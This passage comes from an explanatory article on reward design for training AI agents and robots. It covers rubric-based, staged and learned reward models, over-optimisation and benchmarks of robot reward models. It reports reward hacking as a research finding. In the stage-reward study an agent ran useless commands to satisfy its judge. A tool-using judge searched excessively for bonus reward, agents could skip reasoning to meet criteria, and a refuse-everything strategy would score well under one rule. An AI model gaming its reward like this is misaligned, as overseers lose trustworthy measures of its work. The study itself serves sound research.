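advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward) / standard deviation

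If every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the group's average and the agent learns nothing from the group. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time fails every attempt in about 66% of groups of eight. At a 95% success rate, the same share of groups contains only successes, and the agent learns nothing from those either. When the rewards do differ, every step in a successful attempt gets the same credit, including wasted steps.

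Programmed checks can give partial credit when the correct action is known. If the agent should click a button, a pass-or-fail check gives zero both to a click one pixel outside the button and to a click on the far side of the screen. Some methods instead use a reward that falls smoothly with distance from the button's centre, and more steeply for small buttons.

For vaguer goals, another language model can act as the judge. One system accepts an attempt only when several judgments of its screenshots agree that it succeeded. If a judge wrongly accepts 10% of failures and its errors are independent, three judgments will all accept a failure only 0.1% of the time. But if it recognises 90% of successes, the same rule accepts only 73% of them. The errors usually aren't independent, as with consecutive camera images, so more failures are accepted in practice than this calculation suggests.

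### Written criteria

A list of criteria falls between a programmed check and an overall judgment. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) used such lists to train agents to use tools safely. For each training task, GPT-5.1 wrote yes-or-no criteria in up to four areas: the choice of tools, the inputs given to them, the safety of the final reply and its helpfulness. A criterion might require the agent to call a search tool. A judge model decided whether the agent had refused a request, and programs checked all the other criteria.

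The score in each area is

2 × (weight of the criteria met / weight of all criteria) − 1

which runs from −1 to 1. The reward is a weighted average of the areas. Suppose an agent meets every safety criterion and helpfulness criteria worth three-quarters of the weight in that area. It scores 1 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness, and if safety counts three times as much, the reward is 0.875.

Loye and colleagues compared this with a simpler rule that rewarded refusing harmful requests and using permitted tools on the rest. Of the 2,353 training tasks, 2,000 were harmful, so an agent that refused everything would earn full reward on 85% of the data under that rule. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the average risk score fell from 52.7 to 15.9 with the criteria and to 24.2 with the rule. Scores on a general test of tool use fell slightly, from 83.7 to 79.5 with the criteria and to 80.8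 with the rule.

On another model, training with the simple rule broke tool use completely, while training with the criteria did not. The incentive to refuse may have contributed, though the researchers suspect that this model was unusually sensitive to the design of the reward. The criteria-based reward also needed a penalty of 0.6 for leaving out the reasoning before the final reply, because an agent could otherwise meet the safety criteria more easily by skipping its reasoning.

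The model builds the user's intention into the reward when it writes the list. Anything it leaves out has a weight of zero, like a term missing from a handcrafted reward.

### Scoring the stages of a task

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) adds rewards for intermediate steps to the result of the final tests. The agent first explores the task and writes a plan. A language model turns the plan into stages, each with conditions that should hold when it ends, and assigns every later step to a stage. Programs check the conditions they can decide, and a judge model checks the rest.

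The outcome α and the stage score β are each 1 for success and −1 for failure. The reward for a step is α + 0.5β in a successful attempt and α + 0.2β in a failed one. A third check caps the reward at −1 for steps with pointless commands, such as repeating the same one.

| Attempt | Stage | Ordinary step | Pointless command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Completed | 1.5 | −1 |
| Succeeds | Not completed | 0.5 | −1 |
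| Fails | Completed | −0.8 | −1 |
| Fails | Not completed | −1.2 | −1.2 |

For ordinary steps, any stage of a successful attempt scores higher than any stage of a failed one, so the final result still matters most. Training uses these extra scores only when none of the attempts in a group succeed or at least 75% do, because the final results then differ little between attempts.

One hard task shows how the stage scores can help. Over the first three versions of the agent that Wang and colleagues tested, the outcome stayed at −1 while the stages completed rose from two of eight to four of seven, then to five of six. The fourth version completed five of five and solved the task. The share rose partly because the agent wrote plans with fewer stages. An agent that writes its own plan could also score higher by setting easy stages, but the training limits this by rewarding the planning steps only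 for the final result.

When the researchers removed the check for pointless commands, the agent learned to run commands that satisfied the judge but did nothing useful, such as printing text or rereading a file. Repeated commands became 66.8% more common than before training. The agent solved 49.4% of the problems on a software repair test, compared with 56.0% when the check was in place.

### Too little searching and too much

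Rewarding a useful step can make the agent take that step for its own sake, as the bicycle agent did when it earned reward for approaching its goal. In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) found this effect when rewarding searches. They trained an agent to judge which of two long answers to a question was better, and it could search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical articles before choosing.

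They tried three rewards. The table assumes that choosing the right search tool is worth 0.5.

| What the judge does | Final choice only | Ungated tool reward | Gated tool reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches, chooses correctly | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Doesn't search, chooses correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Searches, chooses wrongly | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Doesn't search, chooses wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the reward depended only on the final choice, the judge stopped searching, gave shorter responses and became less accurate. Searching increases this reward only if it improves the choice, and it may help little when the model can't yet use the results well. Even without searching, a guess between two answers is right half the time.

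With the ungated reward, the judge searched far too much. A judge that searches, ignores the results and guesses earns an average reward of 1, compared with 0.5 for guessing without a search. The gated version rewards tool use only when the final choice is correct, and Hu and colleagues report that this prevented the excessive searching. The gate reduces the average bonus for searching and then guessing from 0.5 to 0.25 but doesn't remove it, since the reward doesn't depend on whether the search influenced the choice. Doubling the weight of the gated tool reward made no significant difference.

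The final judge was 91.3% accurate on new questions of the same kind. A similar model trained on the same 27,000 pairs without search reached 68.0%. Both figures depend on how the researchers labelled the pairs. One language model wrote both answers, one with the source document and one without, and the researchers labelled the answer written with the document as better. This is an easy substitute for a user's opinion, but it can miss what a user cares about when both answers are accurate. On two established benchmarks with different kinds of questions, the judge averaged 78.5%.

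### Scoring an attempt before it ends

Even a reliable final test gives feedback slowly if the agent has to work for a long time before running it. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) predicted the final result from unfinished attempts and trained a coding agent on those predictions.

The researchers first collected complete attempts at each training problem and their test results. A stronger language model compared the good and bad attempts and wrote weighted criteria for that problem, such as whether the agent had reproduced the bug or tested its change. During training, the agent stopped after 40 turns, and a judge model scored the unfinished attempts against the criteria. The advantage of each attempt was its score minus the group average. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities of success, because if the judge adds 0.2 to every score in a group, for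 example, the advantages stay the same.

The researchers trained the agent on three different splits of 500 software problems. It solved 44.5% of the test problems before training, 49.7% after training on full attempts with real test results, and 51.6% after training on early predictions. During training, the last method used 52.7% fewer tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. That figure doesn't include the work of collecting the earlier attempts and writing the criteria. The lead of 1.9 points is small, and the reported margins of error don't cover variation between training runs, so the evidence is stronger for the token saving than for the higher solve rate.

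Stopping early doesn't explain the gain by itself. A third version that completed every attempt and used the real test results, but updated the agent only on the first 40 turns, solved 49.8%. The predictions probably helped by separating attempts that got the same test score. Training with test results discarded 34.3% of groups because all their rewards were equal, while the judge set aside only 9.9% as too similar to compare.

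When two attempts had different test results, the judge's ranking matched those results only 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yao and colleagues suggest that when the two disagree, the judge may be wrong, the deciding step may come after turn 40, or the tests may miss good work in the part the judge saw. They also cite studies in which wrong repairs passed tests of this kind and correct ones failed.

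Part of the user's intention can be lost at each step from the bug description to the tests, to the criteria, and to the judge's reading of half-finished work. The agent also got no training on anything after turn 40, although full attempts averaged about 60 turns. Stopping there worked because agents in these tests rarely abandoned a wrong idea about the cause of a bug. The judge would have much less evidence in a task whose hardest decisions come near the end.

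## Do learned rewards hold up better than handcrafted ones?

Learned rewards don't consistently hold up better than handcrafted ones. They often beat a plain success signal when the agent would rarely succeed without help, and some match the dense rewards that experts write. But training pushes an agent to exploit errors in a learned reward, just as it pushes an agent to exploit loopholes in a handcrafted one. The errors can be harder to find because a learned reward has no written terms to inspect.

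### Early comparisons

*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares a reward learned from demonstrations with two handcrafted ones. In the task, a simulated point has to get around an obstacle and reach a goal within 50 steps. The algorithm trains a policy on its current estimate of the reward and measures how far the policy's actions are from those in 100 demonstrations. It then calculates how a change in the reward would have changed the policy, and adjusts the reward to bring the next policy closer to the demonstrations.

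Learning the reward took 15 million steps. The researchers then froze it and trained a new policy on it for 5 million steps, from starting positions that the demonstrations didn't cover. A policy trained on a sparse reward for reaching the goal got no closer to it. The learned reward did better, but a handcrafted reward for each reduction in distance to the goal did better still. That handcrafted reward is easy to write in a simulator, where the goal's position is known.

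Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, found a closer match between learned and handcrafted rewards by having the designer supply part of the reward. The designer writes simple tests for the stages of a task. For a robot arm that moves an object to a point in the air, the tests check whether the gripper holds the object, whether the object is near the target, and whether everything has stopped moving. For each stage, a classifier learns to tell attempts that got further from attempts that didn't. The reward is

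k + ⅓ × tanh(output of the classifier for stage k)

where k is the number of the current stage. The tanh function squeezes the output into the range from −1 to 1, so a step in stage 1 earns between 0.67 and 1.33, and a step in stage 2 earns between 1.67 and 2.33. However wrong the classifier is, it can't make a step in stage 1 worth more than a step in stage 2. The rewards for later stages are all positive, though, so an agent could gain by lingering if success ended the episode.

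Mu and colleagues learned a reward on one set of objects, froze it, and used it to train new agents on different objects. All agents used the same learning algorithm, with five runs per reward.

| Task | Objects used to learn the reward | New objects | Learned reward compared with the benchmark's handcrafted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place | 74 | About 1,600 | Comparable |
| Turn on a tap | 10 | 50 | Comparable |
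| Open a cabinet door | 4 | 6 | No parity reported |

On all three tasks, the learned reward did better than a reward equal to the stage number alone. It also saved a lot of work. The benchmark's designers spent more than a month on the handcrafted cabinet reward, which has over 100 lines of code and more than 20 adjustable settings, while the stage tests for the same task took seven lines.

However, these tests contain much of the designer's knowledge of the task. When Mu and colleagues kept only the final success test on the pick-and-place task, the learned reward could no longer train new agents. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the details of a reward can be learned than that the whole reward can be.

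More recent results also favour combinations. RDA, which beat human-written rewards in 2026, used a model to evaluate the trained robots' behaviour and revise the reward code, and FLORA added its learned reward to a success signal. Training an agent only on a frozen learned reward is a harder test of that reward, because it is neither revised nor supplemented by a success signal.

### Freezing the reward

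A learned reward can train one policy well and then fail to train the next. Szot and colleagues showed this on a simpler version of their navigation task, with no obstacle and four demonstrations. The table gives the average squared distance from the goal at the end of an episode, over three runs, so lower is better.

| Method | Policy trained while the reward was changing | New policy on the frozen reward, same starting area | New policy on the frozen reward, new starting area |
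|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

Guided cost learning, a neural-network form of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, produced a policy that reached the goal almost exactly. But a new policy trained on the final learned reward ended far from the goal, even when it started in the same area. While the reward was still changing, it only had to improve the current policy, so the final version may have been little use for training a policy from scratch.

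AIRL's reward was high along the four demonstrated paths and low everywhere else. An agent that started between the paths got almost no guidance, so the learned reward was effectively sparse again. With three times as much training, the agent found the goal. BC-IRL also had trouble when the obstacle was present. Its average rose from 0.08 during reward learning to 0.62 for a new policy trained on the frozen reward, although the three runs varied widely.

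A frozen reward can still be more useful than a copied policy. Szot and colleagues collected demonstrations of a simulated arm reaching for nearby goals, then spread the goals over a much larger region. New policies trained there succeeded 76% of the time with BC-IRL's frozen reward and 34% with AIRL's. A policy that copied the demonstrations succeeded 35% of the time, but unlike the new policies, it received no training in the larger region.

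Mu and colleagues also tested ORIL, which learns its reward only from recordings, without letting an agent practise. None of the agents trained on that reward ever succeeded. Mu and colleagues blame flaws in the reward that the agents exploited, which is plausible, but they don't report what the agents did instead.

### Why an accurate reward can train badly

A reward model with a low average error on test data can still be badly wrong in the states an agent will seek out. If a state makes up a share p of the test data, an average error of ε allows an error of up to ε/p in that state. Suppose the robot's gripper covers the camera in one of every 1,000 test images. If the reward model gives 1.5 instead of 0 for that image and is exactly right on the other 999, its average error is only 0.0015. If placing the cup earns 1, an agent that maximises this reward will cover the camera instead.

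Fluri and colleagues (2025) studied this gap theoretically. As Luo and colleagues summarise the result, low prediction error does not guarantee low regret, which is how far a policy's true return falls short of the best possible. Low error on the test data provides a stronger guarantee if the agent's behaviour stays close to that data. For example, if no state becomes more than ten times as common as it was in the test data, the average error can grow at most tenfold.

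For this reason, many training methods subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If β is the weight of the penalty, the ideal result is

new frequency of an attempt ∝ old frequency × exp(reward / β)

A smaller β means stronger optimisation. Suppose a robot puts the right cup on the shelf in 20% of attempts, puts the wrong cup there in 10%, and achieves nothing in the remaining 70%. The table compares two reward models that both give 0.7 for the right cup and 0.1 for achieving nothing. One gives 0.6 for the wrong cup, and the other gives 0.8.

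| Strength of optimisation (1/β) | Wrong cup earns 0.6: right cup | Wrong cup earns 0.6: wrong cup | Wrong cup earns 0.8: right cup | Wrong cup earns 0.8: wrong cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 41% | 17% | 38% | 23% |
| 5 | 68% | 21% | 50% | 41% |
| 20 | 94% | 6% | 21% | 79% |

When the wrong cup earns 0.8, success rises to 50% and then falls to 21%, even though the learned reward keeps increasing. According to Luo and colleagues, researchers have documented this problem, called over-optimisation, in language models and image generators, where a trusted measure declines while the learned reward is still improving.

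When the wrong cup earns 0.6, the model ranks the right cup higher, and success rises throughout. But the wrong cup also becomes twice as common at an optimisation strength of 5, because both outcomes replace attempts that achieve nothing. With weak optimisation, any outcome that earns more than the average reward becomes more common, and the average here is only 0.27.

### The wrong clue

A reward model can also make accurate predictions for the wrong reason. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a neural network to predict the reward on a small grid where an agent earned 1 for reaching and covering a goal block, which appeared in one of two corners. The training data came from an expert agent and included the true rewards, so it contained no human mistakes.

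The network's predictions closely matched the true reward. The researchers then measured which pixels affected its output, and edited images by hand to test their guess about what it had learned. When they removed the goal block, the network predicted a reward close to 1, wherever the agent was. It had learned to output 0 when a goal block was visible and 1 when it wasn't. This works in the original grid because an agent standing on the block hides it.

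The block's visibility is a spurious feature, one that correlates with the reward in the data but doesn't cause it. An equivalent reward for the cup robot would be 1 whenever no cup is on the table, which the robot could earn by knocking the cup to the floor.

Michaud and colleagues found that the faulty reward still trained good policies, even on a grid with goal blocks in both corners. Covering one block on that grid raised the reward's output from slightly below zero to about zero, so it still favoured the right action. The reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that deleted the goal blocks. A reward with strange-looking outputs can therefore still train a successful policy, but that success doesn't prove the reward is sound.

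### Testing 27 reward models on real robots

Robot recordings contain many features that a model could follow instead of the task itself. In a successful attempt, for example, the score should rise as time passes, the arm moves and the object travels. In their November 2026 survey, Liang and colleagues built a benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, to separate such features from progress on the task. It contains 1,117 videos from 52 tasks and five kinds of robot, recorded by up to three cameras. Trained policies controlled the robots, so the failures are ones that real policies make.

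Annotators marked when each part of a task was achieved, failed or undone. They also judged whether each camera view showed enough to assess the task. The survey then grouped selected videos into four contrast suites.

| Suite | Example | What a good reward model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Action and effect | The robot presses a switch, but it doesn't flip | Score this below an attempt that flips the switch |
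| Constraints | The robot puts an object in the wrong place | Score this below a correct placement |
| Reversal | The robot fills a shelf and then knocks it over | Lower the score when the shelf falls |
| Visibility | The camera doesn't show the decisive part of the scene | Report that it can't tell, or become less certain |

The 27 evaluators included 19 specialised models, seven general-purpose vision-language models and one model that chooses between fixed answers.

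The best final scores were good enough for choosing between whole attempts. In 28 tasks where some attempts got further than others, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time, while a random choice would have picked it 44% of the time. The 10% of attempts with the highest Robometer scores were all fully completed, compared with 47% of attempts in a random selection.

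Some learned reward models give failed attempts high scores much more often than others. Liang and colleagues counted how many of the 34 failed attempts in the action and constraint suites scored at least as high as a typical success on the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder and 9% for Robometer, but 50% for VLAC-Cut and 72% for VLAC-8B.

Step-by-step scores were less reliable. Liang and colleagues compared the models' scores with the annotations at one-second intervals. The state of the task improved or worsened in 17,381 intervals. It worsened in 1,702 of them, usually because an attempt failed or the robot dropped something. The table shows how well some of the models recognised these setbacks. The last column gives the correlation between the score and elapsed time in successful attempts, a common way to evaluate such models.

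| Model | Setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real | Correlation with elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 4% | 21% | 0.81 |
| Robometer | 26% | 18% | 0.83 |
| VLAC-Cut | 27% | 28% | 0.70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, scoring a whole video | 24% | 74% | 0.90 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, comparing two images | 36% | 33% | Not measured |
| A clock | 0% | None reported | 1.00 |

A model that only reports elapsed time gets a perfect correlation without using the video, so a high value in that column is weak evidence that a model can judge progress on the task. About nine in ten changes were improvements, and a rule that always predicted progress beat half of the specialised models on a measure that weights improvements and setbacks equally. When an attempt went backwards or ended unfinished, nearly two-thirds of the evaluators usually tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

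General-purpose models also detected drops far more often than wrong placements, which look like progress unless checked against the instruction. Robometer detected 55% of the setbacks in which the robot undid earlier progress, and VLAC-Cut detected 15%, but these figures come from only seven attempts.

None of the models could indicate that a view showed too little to judge progress. When the videos contained no evidence about the task, six of the seven general-purpose models still labeled 55% to 99% of image comparisons as showing progress, partly because the prompt had no "can't tell" option. When the same models scored whole videos, their scores stayed nearly constant.

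The benchmark evaluates the models' scores but does not test policies trained on them. A policy trained with a model that misses most setbacks might still perform well if it rarely causes them. A model that looks accurate on the benchmark might also reward a mistake that becomes common during training.

### Training on a frozen reward model

Luo and colleagues tested this second possibility in *CriticHack*. A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Before training, the policy opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and instead opened the upper drawer further in 14.1%. They trained copies of this policy on frozen learned rewards and on the simulator's measure of whether the task was complete, with 5,040 attempts per training run.

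| Reward | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |

The completion signal was a better reward than either learned model, mainly because it didn't train the robot to open the wrong drawer. The difference also appeared on a physical arm. In 120 trials for each reward, policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 10.0% for those trained on the completion signal and 8.3% before training. This comparison favours a handcrafted reward that relies on directly measuring the drawer's position, so a designer without that measurement couldn't use it.

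Given a random success and a random failure from the starting policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, but most failures achieved little and were easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, so training made both outcomes more common, as in the cup example. Someone who checked only the reward model's overall accuracy and the robot's success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

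Robometer seems to have recognised that a drawer was being opened, but not which drawer the instruction named. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

In a different task, a robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with a similar cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second of the two positions, whichever cube was there. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that it would increase wrong stacks only when the decoy was in that position. With the decoy there, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. When the cubes were swapped, wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero and success rose to 88%.

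### Do the remedies work?

**Updating the reward** can correct errors as the agent finds them. VICE, for example, added the robot's own states to its failure examples. But the update needs a reliable source of corrections. Adding an attempt on the wrong drawer to the data won't help if nothing marks it as a failure.

Updating the reward during training also doesn't ensure that the final reward will work for another agent. Mu and colleagues compared their method with a version of GAIL that also received the stage tests. Both methods trained successful policies while the reward was changing, but only the reward from their method worked on new objects. GAIL's discriminator learns to tell the agent from the demonstrator, so it has nothing left to distinguish once the agent matches the demonstrator. Mu and colleagues' method instead learns to separate successes from failures, which remain different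 even after the agent has learned the task.

VLAC-Cut was trained on recordings that included failures and recoveries, and it detected setbacks from a single camera better than the other specialised models. It still missed most cases where the robot undid its own work. Robometer was also trained on data that included failures, but it still made the wrong-drawer errors. The training examples probably have to cover the particular mistake. Luo and colleagues recommend adding recordings of the right action on the wrong object, but they didn't train a new reward model to test this.

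More examples also bring more labelling errors. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had a model score robot videos from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. In 20.15% of the pairs, the video with the lower score won the comparison. Their method treats the comparisons as correct and changes the scores as little as possible to match them. For example, if the winner scored 3 and the loser scored 5, both scores become 4.

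This removed every such conflict from the training data. On new examples, the resulting model's scores and comparisons agreed 71.9% of the time, compared with 57.3% for RoboReward. However, a model's scores and comparisons could agree and still both be wrong, for example if both consistently favored the wrong drawer.

In the drawer task, limiting optimisation only slowed the damage. Wrong-drawer failures increased as the policy moved further from its starting point, at every stage of training that Luo and colleagues checked. Stopping earlier would have reduced these failures, but success would also have improved less.

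**Adding a reliable success check** has stronger support. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on outcomes labelled by the simulator. Using this classifier as the reward raised success without increasing wrong-drawer failures. A designer who also wants to keep the learned score can use it as a potential so that it doesn't outweigh the success reward, but a bad potential can still slow or stop learning.

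In simulation, Luo and colleagues removed credit for moving the wrong object without using outcome labels. After each attempt, their program put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original position, redrew the images and had Robometer score those instead. If an attempt opened only the upper drawer, which the instruction didn't name, the redrawn images looked as if nothing had happened.

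On the drawer task, training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points. It also eliminated wrong stacks in the stacking arrangement where Robometer had done harm, and raised success there from 19% to 82%. A simpler rule, which gave zero reward whenever another object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

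Designers can look for this kind of problem before training. Luo and colleagues run the starting policy, label the results and compare the average reward for a mistake with the average for the attempts it could replace. If the mistake earns more, they expect it to become more common. The check took 120 to 512 attempts and was correct in all nine of their studies, including seven where they made the prediction before training. But someone has to know which mistake to look for, and training can produce behaviour that the starting policy never showed.

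### Which errors matter for which use?

Liang and colleagues conclude that a reward model has to be more accurate when a policy optimises its score more strongly. In their tests, no model was reliable enough to monitor a robot or guide its training step by step.

| Use | Errors it can tolerate | Errors that do the most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best finished attempt | Missed setbacks along the way, or scores that are all too high | A failure that ranks above every success |
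| Filtering recordings for training | Some rejected successes | Failures that score like successes |
| Stopping a robot or calling a person | A poor ranking of finished attempts | Missed setbacks, false alarms and overconfidence when the view is blocked |
| Guiding training as a potential, with a reliable success check | Errors that cancel over an episode | Errors that keep the agent from succeeding at all |
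| Serving as the only training reward | A constant error in episodes of fixed length | Any error the agent can learn to produce repeatedly |

Even choosing the highest-scoring attempt becomes risky when there are many attempts. Suppose one attempt in 200 is a failure that outscores every success. If the robot makes ten independent attempts, the chance of choosing such a failure is about 5%. With 500 attempts, it is about 92%.
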